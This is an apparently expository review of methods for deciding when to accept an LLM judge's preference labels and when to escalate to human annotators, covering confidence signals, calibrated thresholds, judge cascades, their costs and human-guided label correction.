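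Simulated Annotators did worse than the plain label probability here, the opposite of the result in *Trust or Escalate*. One likely reason is that Badshah and colleagues counted the five simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities. The only possible scores were therefore 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so many pairs had the same score.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) did average the probabilities, and still found smaller gains than Jung and colleagues did for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval. Across five open judges, Simulated Annotators raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 over label probability on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. On AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and TL;DR, the gain was at most about 0.03 and sometimes slightly negative.

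### Learning a confidence score

Jin and colleagues also found that the judge's agreement with humans did not always rise with its confidence, whether they measured confidence by label probability or Simulated Annotators. A stricter confidence threshold can therefore give a router worse labels. To fix this, they train a small neural network to rank the judge's verdicts by how likely they are to match the human label.

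The network takes the judge's probability under each of 155 prompts and outputs one score between 0 and 1. Like Simulated Annotators, the method uses five examples from each of five annotators, but it prompts the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five annotators give 155 prompts.

Training compares a verdict that matched the human label, with score c₊, and one that did not, with score c₋. The loss is

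$$\log\left(1+e^{-(c_+-c_--\gamma)/0.1}\right)$$

where γ is the margin by which the matching verdict should lead. With γ = 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 are in the right order but too close together, and the loss is 1.31. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6 it falls to 0.31.

A wide margin requires the network to separate good verdicts from bad ones clearly, which may be impossible if the human labels are noisy. Narrowing it makes training easier but gives a weaker guarantee that the ranking will hold on new pairs. The method therefore adjusts the margin, γ, during training by minimising the ranking loss plus a penalty that grows with the network's weights and shrinks as γ increases.

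The AUROC figures for Qwen2.5-72B show how much the margin contributes:

| Signal | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.599 | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.627 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.751 | 0.631 |
| Learned score without a margin | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.761 | 0.658 |
| Learned score with adaptive margin | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.784 | 0.702 |

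The full method beat Simulated Annotators by 0.03 to 0.10 across all five judges and four datasets. It also raised coverage by 2 to 6 percentage points over Simulated Annotators in a chain of judges ending with GPT-OSS-120B, with a target of 85% human agreement.

That is a modest saving for a lot of extra work. At one cent per call, 155 calls cost $1.55, more than the $1.30 for a human label. A small judge that writes only one letter would be much cheaper, but even at a tenth of a cent per call, the score costs 15.5 cents a pair. Jin and colleagues also used about 3,000 additional training examples for each dataset, while Simulated Annotators needs only 25. A project that has already bought thousands of human labels could try the method, but one starting from nothing should probably begin by averaging over both answer orders.

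### Judges that reason before they answer

In most of these tests, the judge chose a label without writing out any reasoning. Radharapu and colleagues tested judges that reason first, including GPT-OSS-20B and J1, a family of models trained for judging. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct, token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.52 for five of the seven judges, about what guessing would give, and 0.60 and 0.64 for the other two. Stated confidence did at least as well for all seven and reached 0.69 for the best two.

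This reverses the order Badshah and colleagues found. A reasoning judge has usually settled on a winner in the text before its verdict, so the probability of the final letter probably contains little information about whether the reasoning was sound. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also recommends asking for a probability. On 490 pairs, the judge's stated probabilities were off by an average of 0.12 across five confidence bands, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The stated probabilities still needed correcting, because A won only 46% of the time in the band where the judge gave it an average probability of 0.69.

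Whether repeated sampling or stated confidence is better calibrated depends on the judge. On preferences from Chatbot Arena users, the share of ten runs that gave the majority verdict had a calibration error of 0.065 for Qwen 32B and 0.223 for Llama 70B. Stated confidence was worse for Qwen, at 0.194, but better for Llama, at 0.121. A project that changes its judge therefore has to test the signals again.

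Radharapu and colleagues' own method is a probe, a linear model that predicts whether the judge's verdict is right from its internal activations at the end of its answer. It needs only one run of the judge, and on the same preferences its calibration error was 0.077 for Qwen and 0.047 for Llama. But it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled verdicts. It also underestimated the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, where they made fewer mistakes, so a router would escalate too many pairs there. On JudgeBench its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.71, only slightly better than asking the judge for its confidence.

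Longer reasoning may not make a judge's confidence more reliable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, though the models were not acting as judges. It also matters when the judge states its confidence. According to *CALIBER* (2026), confidence stated before reasoning should estimate how often the model would solve the problem, while confidence stated afterwards should estimate how likely this particular answer is to be right. A router needs the second estimate to decide whether to accept a label, and could use the first to help decide whether to call the judge at all.

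These reasoning judges had at most 109 billion parameters and are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the figures may understate how well current judges perform. Newer judges still make confident mistakes, and other models often share them. In one sample from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev made 12 errors with a confidence of 0.89 or more, and three LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts. Independent errors would have produced about 18 matches.

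A project can measure the AUROC of its own judge's confidence on pairs that people have already labelled, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the judge gets a quarter of 300 labelled pairs wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.63 to 0.77. A sample of this size can be used to reject a signal that is no better than guessing, but it is usually too small to show which of two good signals is better.

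## Setting the threshold below which a judge's label is not accepted

The router accepts a judge's label if its confidence score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise escalates it. A threshold of 0.9 doesn't limit errors among the accepted labels to 10%, because judges tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold by comparing the judge with a sample of human labels, and leave a margin in case the judge agrees with that sample more often than it would with human labels overall.

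### The procedure

1. Draw a few hundred pairs at random from the pool that the judge will label, and buy human labels for them. This is the calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 pairs in their main tests, with the majority label wherever several people had labelled a pair.
2. Choose a tolerated disagreement rate α, the largest acceptable share of accepted labels that differ from the human label. Also choose a failure probability δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with a threshold that breaks this limit.
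3. Run the judge on the calibration set and record its label and confidence for each pair.
4. List the candidate thresholds from strict to lax before comparing any of the judge's labels with the human ones.
5. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted labels, n, and the disagreements among them, k. Then compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate:

$$R^{+}=\sup\{R: P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\}$$

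Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n labels if each has probability R of disagreeing. The bound is the highest rate R at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ.

6. If the bound is at most α, repeat step 5 at the next threshold. Stop when the bound first exceeds α, and use the last threshold that passed. If the first one fails, accept no labels from this judge.

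### A worked example

Take α = δ = 0.10 and these invented results from 500 calibration pairs:

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Raw rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 3 | 3.3% | 7.3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% | 11.1% | Fail |

The project uses a threshold of 0.90, which accepts 40% of the judge's labels. If the true disagreement rate at that threshold were 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer disagreements only about 3% of the time. At 0.85, a true rate of 10% would produce 22 or fewer disagreements in a sample of 260 about 24% of the time, so the raw rate of 8.5% is too weak as evidence that the true rate is below 10%. The 0.85 threshold would have passed with 19 or fewer disagreements.

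The bound gets closer to the raw rate as the sample grows. With a raw rate of 6%, the bound is 10.3% for 100 accepted labels, 8.8% for 200 and 7.6% for 500. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted labels to pass. A list of thresholds that starts at 0.999, where the judge might accept only five calibration pairs, would fail at the first threshold. The project can avoid this by choosing the starting threshold from the confidence scores alone, before looking at any disagreements.

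Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order and the stopping rule, together known as fixed-sequence testing, prevent this. Suppose 0.87 is the first threshold on the list with a true disagreement rate above 10%. The procedure can't end at a bad threshold unless 0.87 passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Searching the whole list for the laxest threshold that passes would lose this protection.

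The limit applies to the average over all accepted labels, so the labels near the threshold can be much worse. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 60 labels, and 10 of them (17%) disagree with people. A team that knows how much harm a wrong label does may prefer a higher threshold, as Chow's rule would recommend.

### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the procedure chooses a threshold at which accepted labels match the human label at least 1 − α of the time. If δ is 0.1 and many projects each drew their own calibration set, at least 90% of them would get a threshold that meets this target. A project's team could not tell from its calibration set alone whether its threshold did.

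Badshah and colleagues propose a rule that accepts more labels but gives a weaker guarantee. It picks the most lenient threshold at which the number of disagreements plus one is at most αn. In the example, 22 + 1 is less than 0.10 × 260 = 26, so the rule would accept the 0.85 threshold that failed above. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and the error rate from a single set can be considerably higher. With a fine-tuned judge on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% against a 10% target, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many of the runs must have exceeded the target. A project building one dataset from one calibration set has good reason to prefer the stricter procedure.

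The difference in coverage can be large. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge on MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues accepted 50.4% of pairs with their own method and 20.0% with Jung and colleagues' method. But Badshah and colleagues used a vote-counting version of Simulated Annotators, which gave so many pairs the same score that, in effect, only unanimous pairs could pass. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the stricter guarantee reduces coverage.

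Both guarantees assume that the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same population, and that the judge and its prompt do not change. They also require the project to choose the judge and prompt before using the calibration set. If it tries ten prompts on the same 500 pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage, δ no longer describes the risk.

The human labels in the calibration set must also represent the target label well. Random mistakes in them make the threshold stricter. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels, the same judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 50.6% to 13.7%. Flipping 15% reduced it to zero. If α is below the error rate of the human labels, the router may therefore accept almost none of the judge's labels. Mistakes that people share with the judge, such as those caused by favouring long answers, make the threshold looser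 because the procedure counts them as agreement.

### From cheap judges to strong ones

A cascade applies the procedure to several judges in turn. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B and passed a pair to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4, whenever the current judge's confidence was below its threshold. If GPT-4's confidence was also below its threshold, the pair got no label.

Each of the three judges has its own threshold, calibrated only on the pairs that earlier judges declined. Each judge gets a failure probability of δ/3, which keeps the total risk at δ. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it is within the limit whenever all three are. The smaller failure probability makes each test harder to pass. In the worked example, 12 disagreements in 200 would still pass, but the bound would rise from 8.8% to just under 10%.

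Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% human agreement and δ = 0.10. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement on the accepted test pairs reached the target. Each pair had only one human label, so agreement here means matching one person's choice.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every label accepted | 100% | 0.0% |
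| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Cascade, confidence of at least 0.85 | 79.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4, raw calibration rate below 15% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with calibrated thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Accepting every label with a stated level of confidence almost never met the target. Choosing the threshold by the raw disagreement rate met it only about half the time, as expected from a rule with no margin for error. The calibrated cascade met the target in 91.0% of runs and accepted slightly more labels than the disagreement-rate rule. Results were similar for TL;DR summaries with a 90% target, where the cascade accepted 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of runs.

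On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of the accepted labels but was called on about 48% of all pairs, because the two cheaper judges labelled only the other 52%. The cascade accepted GPT-4's label for 11% of all pairs and accepted no label for the remaining 37%.

Jin and colleagues tried the procedure with newer judges, again with a target of 85%, δ = 0.10 and 500 calibration pairs. Both of their cascades ended with GPT-OSS-120B. With Simulated Annotators as the confidence score, the target should have been met in about 90% of runs or more, but was often missed:

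| Dataset | Llama3-8B, then Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-7B, then Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 37.0% |

Their learned confidence score raised every figure, but HH-RLHF still reached only 51.6% and 42.8%. They attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the guarantee from fixed-sequence testing holds for any confidence score. An erratic score should only make the procedure stop early, which reduces coverage. Random splits of one dataset should also satisfy the assumption of a common population. With plain label probabilities, both cascades missed the target in every run on HH-RLHF while accepting 59% and 72% of pairs. That outcome is extremely unlikely under the theory, so the experiment probably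 departed from the procedure. A project can guard against similar problems in its own code by checking the chosen threshold on labelled pairs kept out of calibration.

An erratic confidence score is a bigger problem when a judge picks the best of many answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement at 20 thresholds. With Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the stricter of two thresholds had the lower agreement in 14% of comparisons when there were five answers and 34% when there were twenty. The paper's method first makes a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then calibrates a threshold for choosing from the shortlist. With this method, the stricter threshold had the lower agreement on the final choice in at most 2% of comparisons. However, errors at the two stages compound, so allowing a 10% error rate at each stage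 guarantees only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, agreement.

### What the cascade costs

Jung and colleagues report saving up to 40% on API fees compared with GPT-4 when GPT-4 uses the same number of simulated annotators as the cascade. Each simulated annotator requires another call. The table lists the cost of one plain GPT-4 call per pair as 1.

| Simulated annotators | GPT-4 alone | Cascade | Cascade's coverage |
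|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 60.9% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 61.5% |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.92 | 62.1% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.85 | 63.2% |

The cascade reaches 63.2% coverage with five simulated annotators, but this version costs almost three times as much as one plain GPT-4 call. The cascade is cheaper than a plain call only with a single simulated annotator, when it costs 34% less but leaves 39% of pairs unlabelled. These figures include OpenAI's fees but not the cost of running Mistral-7B.

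Human labels for the declined pairs matter much more to the budget. Suppose a plain GPT-4 call costs one cent and a project sends each declined pair to one person for $1.30. On 10,000 pairs, moving from one simulated annotator to five raises the API bill from about $66 to $285, but it also raises coverage by 2.3 points, which saves 230 human labels worth $299. Five simulated annotators are therefore slightly cheaper overall, although they would waste money in a project that discards declined pairs.

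A cascade with lower API fees can cost more overall for the same reason. With an 80% target and one simulated annotator, the cascade with GPT-4 cost 0.215 and accepted 77.6% of pairs. A version with Mixtral-8x7B in place of GPT-4 cost 0.126 and accepted 68.3%. At the same prices, the Mixtral version would save about $9 in API fees on 10,000 pairs but need 930 more human labels, which would cost $1,209.

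### Different types of prompt

A judge can meet a limit of α = 10% on its average disagreement rate and still have a much higher rate on one group of prompts. Suppose 80% of the accepted labels are for chat prompts and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 20% are for mathematics and 25% of those are wrong. The overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%, which is within the limit. A group that makes up a share p of the accepted labels can have an error rate as high as α/p, so every label in a group that makes up a tenth of them could be wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) demonstrates the same problem for language models that call software tools and sets separate limits for different parts of a call.

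A project can also calibrate a separate threshold for each type of prompt, but each type then needs enough human labels. If 5% of a type's accepted labels disagree with the human labels, about 80 accepted calibration labels are enough to pass at α = δ = 0.10, while 60 are too few. Prompts of rare types may have to go to human annotators by default. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) automatically sets a certified threshold for each known type of input and a more cautious one for unfamiliar inputs.

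*JEV-as-a-Judge* illustrates the benefit for a cascade from JEV to GPT-6. With a threshold chosen by the raw rate on about 100 labels from the project's own data, the cascade had a 45% risk of being more than two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. Using a confidence bound reduced the risk to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each workload reduced it to under 1%. These figures compare the cascade with GPT-6 and don't guarantee a level of agreement with humans.

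The mix of prompts can also change after calibration. If mathematics grows from 20% to 50% of the accepted labels in the example, the overall disagreement rate rises from 9% to 15%, even though the judge's accuracy on each type is unchanged. A team that knows the new proportions can reweight its calibration results. *CS-WCP* (2026) addresses the case where the new proportions are uncertain.

### When the answers change

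A project may calibrate its threshold on answers from one language model and use it on answers from another. Jung and colleagues tested this by splitting Chatbot Arena so that no model had answers in both the calibration set and the test set.

| Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
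| 90% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The guarantee held at every target, though coverage at the 85% target was lower than the 63.2% in the main test. This is encouraging, but the change was mild. The researchers divided the models at random, so the two groups did not differ systematically, and the prompts came from the same platform. A new model that writes longer or more persuasive mistakes than any model in the calibration set could be a much harder test.

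Badshah and colleagues found that larger changes in the data pushed error rates above the target. Thresholds calibrated on RewardBench for a 10% error rate had error rates of 15% to 20% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where the judges were less accurate. Thresholds calibrated on those two benchmarks had error rates of only 4% to 7% on RewardBench, but they accepted fewer labels than they could have. For Qwen2.5-32B, a threshold calibrated on MT-Bench accepted 67% of RewardBench pairs, while one calibrated on RewardBench accepted 98%.

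Changing the prompt template can have the same effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on question answering. After a switch to a template that asked for reasoning, the error rate at the old threshold was 20.3%, against a limit of 10%. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples from the new template lowered it to 6.7%. After a switch to a more formal template, the error rate was 7.8%, within the limit, and recalibrating made no difference.

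Recalibrating with 300 new human labels at $1.30 each costs $390, which is cheap compared with labelling a whole dataset. It makes sense whenever the judge, its prompt or the answer-writing model changes. During RLHF the answer-writing model changes continually, so a project could recalibrate with each batch of human labels and use small random audits to detect problems in between. The new calibration pairs should be a random sample of all pairs that reach the judge, because the hard pairs that the router has already sent to people don't represent the pairs whose judge labels it accepts.

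### The pairs that no judge accepts

The procedure gives no label to a declined pair. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and flags a case for human review if the search doesn't help. In its experiments, no one reviews the flagged cases, and the evaluation excludes them.

A dataset builder has to drop the declined pairs or label them another way, and the guarantee doesn't cover labels added by people. In the Chatbot Arena test, the cascade accepted 63.2% of pairs with an average agreement of 85.8%. If human labels for the remaining 36.8% were right 75% of the time, the finished dataset would be 0.632 × 85.8% + 0.368 × 75%, or about 82%, accurate. That is below the 85% target, although the accepted labels met it.

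## Directing human annotators to the judge's mistakes

A confidence threshold catches a judge's mistakes only when the judge is unsure. Confident mistakes stay among the accepted labels, while people spend much of their time on uncertain pairs that the judge labelled correctly. Three procedures use other evidence to decide where human effort should go. In *RLTHF*, people correct labels that a reward model contradicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to locate a reward model's errors and to provide examples for LLM annotators. *CoAct* adds checks on confident labels when the pairs are unlike those already verified.

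### Labels that a reward model contradicts

*RLTHF* first has an LLM label every pair. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels and look for labels it fails to reproduce. Suppose the LLM labels ten pairs about stale bread, picking the answer about starch in nine and the answer about dry air in the tenth. A reward model trained on all ten will probably learn to score the starch answer higher in every pair. Its disagreement with the tenth label suggests that the label is wrong.

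For every pair, the procedure calculates

$$\Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$$

where "chosen" means the answer that the LLM picked. A large positive Δ means that the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and a negative Δ means that it scores the other answer higher. Sorted from highest to lowest, the values form a curve that falls steeply, levels off and falls steeply again. Three points on the curve determine what happens to each label:

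- The elbow is where the first steep fall ends. Labels to its left are mostly right.
- The knee is where the second steep fall begins. Labels to its right are the least reliable.
- The reflection point lies to the right of the knee, where Δ is the negative of its value at the elbow. If Δ is 3 at the elbow, it is −3 at the reflection point.

Beyond the reflection point, the procedure reverses the LLM's labels automatically. At Δ = −3, the reward model assigns a 95% probability to the answer that the LLM rejected, so the researchers consider a human check unnecessary. Human annotators start at the reflection point and work back towards the knee until they finish the batch.

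The next reward model trains on the human labels and on LLM labels from the left part of the curve. The back-off ratio sets how far short of the knee this selection stops. A high ratio excludes more wrong labels but also many kinds of pair. The researchers set it at 60% for the first three rounds and lowered it to 10% as the labels improved. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the training set. The default is four, because the few corrections would otherwise have little influence among all the LLM labels.

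All of this happens on a random quarter of the dataset, and people label another 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labels the whole dataset, including the three-quarters that no annotator has seen.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6% on new pairs. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 labels. At $1.30 each, these would cost about $12,600, compared with $209,000 for labelling every pair.

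The choice of LLM made little difference once humans had labeled 10% of the data. Before that, GPT-4o mini was 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR. Afterward, it was 0.4 points behind on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points ahead on TL;DR. A project that plans to have humans correct some labels may therefore not need the best LLM for the initial labeling.

### How much the choice of pairs contributed

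The researchers compared their procedure with a simpler one, in which people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs and the LLM labels the rest. On HH-RLHF, the full procedure gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label, which implies that the random labels added just under one point. We would expect about that much, because if a quarter of the LLM's labels are wrong, human labels for a random 6% of pairs can correct only 1.5% of the dataset.

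But the random baseline also lacked back-off and amplification, and the ablations show that these matter a great deal. The researchers ran them with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller:

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After five rounds with human labels but no back-off or amplification | 75.8% | 76.0% |
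| After five rounds of the full procedure | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Carefully chosen human labels added only about a point on their own, similar to randomly chosen ones. The large gain came from combining them with a cleaner training set and giving them more weight in it. Nobody tested randomly chosen human labels with the same back-off and amplification, so the experiments don't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

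Collecting the human labels over several rounds was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once. But batches of 4% had no clear advantage over batches of 8%, and the researchers recommend about two batches. That would suit a project whose data vendor delivers weekly.

### Where the "human" labels came from

No annotators took part in these experiments. When the procedure called for a human label, the researchers looked it up in a modified version of the original dataset, which they treated as the ground truth. To make this version, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

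By that standard, the original annotators were right almost exactly as often as GPT-4o, about 75% of the time on HH-RLHF and 80% on TL;DR. Similar annotators might therefore have corrected far fewer of GPT-4o's labels than the stored labels did. The reversals also made the target labels easier for a reward model to learn by removing those it could not reproduce.

The researchers argue that the reversals corrected human errors. A language model trained with DPO on the reversed labels won 55.7% of comparisons with its starting model on HH-RLHF, compared with 51.0% for a model trained on the original labels. On TL;DR, the win rates were 60.2% and 59.4%. Many of the reversed labels probably were mistakes, but others may have recorded a reasonable minority view. In a real project, pairs on which people disagree would tend to cluster near the knee, since no consistent pattern explains their labels.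 Annotators would then spend part of the budget on pairs like the two goldfish poems.

The final test used the finished datasets to train a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives its win rate against the starting model on about 4,000 prompts, with GPT-4o as the first labeller:

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
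| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Stored human labels after the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the winners, so the claim that the procedure beats full human labelling depends on an LLM's preferences as well as on the reversed labels. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The improvement over GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF is much too large to be sampling error, but the lead of about two points over the stored human labels is weaker evidence of a real difference.

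### Human labels as examples for LLM annotators

In *RLTHF*, a human label corrects one pair directly and affects others only through the reward model. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI also put human labels in the prompts of LLM annotators, where one label can help annotate many similar pairs.

Skywork-Reward-V2 collected 40 million existing preference pairs, mostly with LLM-written answers. LLMs first described each pair by its type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and how an annotator should decide. People then verified a small set of pairs. They could use these descriptions, search engines and LLMs, but had to make the final decision themselves.

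Each of eight rounds starts by testing the current reward model on the verified pairs. Let p be the probability that it gives to the answer people chose. A search then retrieves k similar unverified pairs, where

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. At p = 0.7, 8 × 0.3 is 2.4, so k is 3. At p = 0.95, k is 1. Every verified pair that the reward model gets wrong has k = 8, even if the model was nearly certain of the wrong answer. A rule based on the reward model's uncertainty would miss such a pair, but this one can find it because people have already supplied the right label.

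Suppose a pharmacist has verified the dialysis pair and the reward model gives the pharmacist's choice a probability of 0.05. The search might find eight other pairs about drug doses for patients with kidney failure. Several strong LLMs label these pairs, with up to eight similar verified pairs in each prompt. Each LLM gives several verdicts, which the procedure combines first within each model and then across models. The next reward model trains on the resulting labels, while the human labels are used mainly to test it and guide the LLMs.

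After about a million pairs, the second stage runs without people. It uses two reward models, the best one from the first stage and a "gold" one trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best model gives an existing label a probability above 0.5, the LLMs don't relabel the pair. Otherwise, they judge it again with human examples in the prompt. The label stays only if the gold model agrees with it and either the best model or the LLMs do too.

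A cut-off of 0.5 is very lenient for a single model, so the gold model's agreement is an important safeguard. People who checked samples of the results for Liu and colleagues agreed with 86% of the labels that the two models kept and 92% of those that the models reversed. With two reward models from the previous Skywork generation, agreement was only 71% and 60%, respectively.

### What the human labels added

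The first-round experiments compared reward models by their average score on several benchmarks. Adding pairs filtered by LLMs alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the LLMs similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over using them without examples, which recovered part of the benefit of human labelling at much lower cost.

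Liu and colleagues also followed the process for eight rounds with and without human guidance. Both versions started at 71.0. Filtering with human guidance reached 79.0, compared with 74.2 for the best reward model and LLMs alone. When they also reversed the labels that the filters rejected and kept those pairs, the scores were 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three papers that human labels remain useful alongside LLMs, although they didn't repeat the comparison for the second stage.

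Annotators also improved the score more when they had more to consult. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Those who also had the LLM-written descriptions raised it by 1.1 points, and those who had search engines and LLM assistants as well raised it by 3.2. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. For pairs with a factual answer, giving annotators good tools may help more than buying more labels made without them.

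A comparison of labels supports the same conclusion. On objective pairs, LLMs without human guidance matched the verified label 75% of the time, people without LLM tools 81%, and LLMs with human curation and similar examples 93%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. This evidence is less convincing because the people who made the verified labels had used LLM tools themselves, which gives the methods that use LLMs an advantage.

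Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months. Liu and colleagues put the total below 500,000 verified pairs, though their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week implies closer to 100,000. They estimate that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, well below the $1 or more that Lambert gives for a typical human label. Some of the annotators were co-authors who received no extra pay, so another project would probably pay more.

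The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide on. This makes sense if the goal is a clear majority label, but it leaves few pairs from which a reward model could learn how people's preferences differ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may not capture minority preferences.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench, higher than the scores Xu and colleagues quoted for an earlier leading reward model and for the judge DeepSeek-R1. Human effort that improves the reward model can therefore also reduce the number of pairs a router needs to escalate.

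### Confident labels that nobody has checked

*RLTHF* can't use the reward model to detect a mistake that the model has learned. If the LLM had picked the dry-air answer in all ten bread pairs, Δ would be high for every pair and *RLTHF* would treat the labels as reliable. Humans do check labels from the left end of the curve, but only for less than 0.1% of the data, which is at most 161 pairs for HH-RLHF. A mistake that affects 2% of the labels in that region would appear about three times in such a sample and could easily be mistaken for noise.

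*CoAct* reserves half of its human annotation budget for confident labels. It works on questions with a definite answer, such as school mathematics problems. The language model answers each question eight times. The procedure then pairs an answer that gives the most common result with one that gives the least common result, and labels the first as better. The consistency score is the share of attempts that give the most common result, so if six of the eight give 42, the score is 6/8. A label counts as confident if its score is at least 4/8 on the two mathematics datasets or at least 5/8 on the physics one.

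In each round, the annotator checks 300 labels. Half are the labels with the lowest consistency scores. The other half are confident labels on questions far from those whose labels the annotator has already confirmed. Distance is measured in the model's last hidden layer. For example, a model whose confirmed labels are all on percentage questions might give consistent but wrong labels on compound interest questions. If the annotator finds that a label is wrong, the procedure reverses it.

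In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, the annotator rejected 83% to 87% of the confident labels chosen by distance, depending on the dataset. Choosing the least consistent confident labels gave an error rate of 70% to 74%, and choosing at random gave a much lower one. Distance was therefore very good at finding confident mistakes here, and reversing all the labels chosen this way without checking them would have been right more often than leaving them alone.

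The annotator was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and no human took part. GPT-5 without the answers led to similar results. These results are useful for mathematics, where an answer key or a strong model can replace a person, but they are weak evidence about preferences between emails or poems. Emails and poems have no final answer to count, so the consistency score would also need a substitute.

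After four rounds, the model trained with *CoAct* was more accurate than those trained with four simpler selection methods:

| Model and dataset | Before training | Best simpler method | *CoAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama3-8B, MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.6% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct (physics) | 7.7% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
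| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The lead ranges from 0.3 to 4.8 points, less than the 4 to 8 points claimed in the paper's introduction. The physics test has only 156 questions, so a lead of 1.1 points there amounts to less than two questions.

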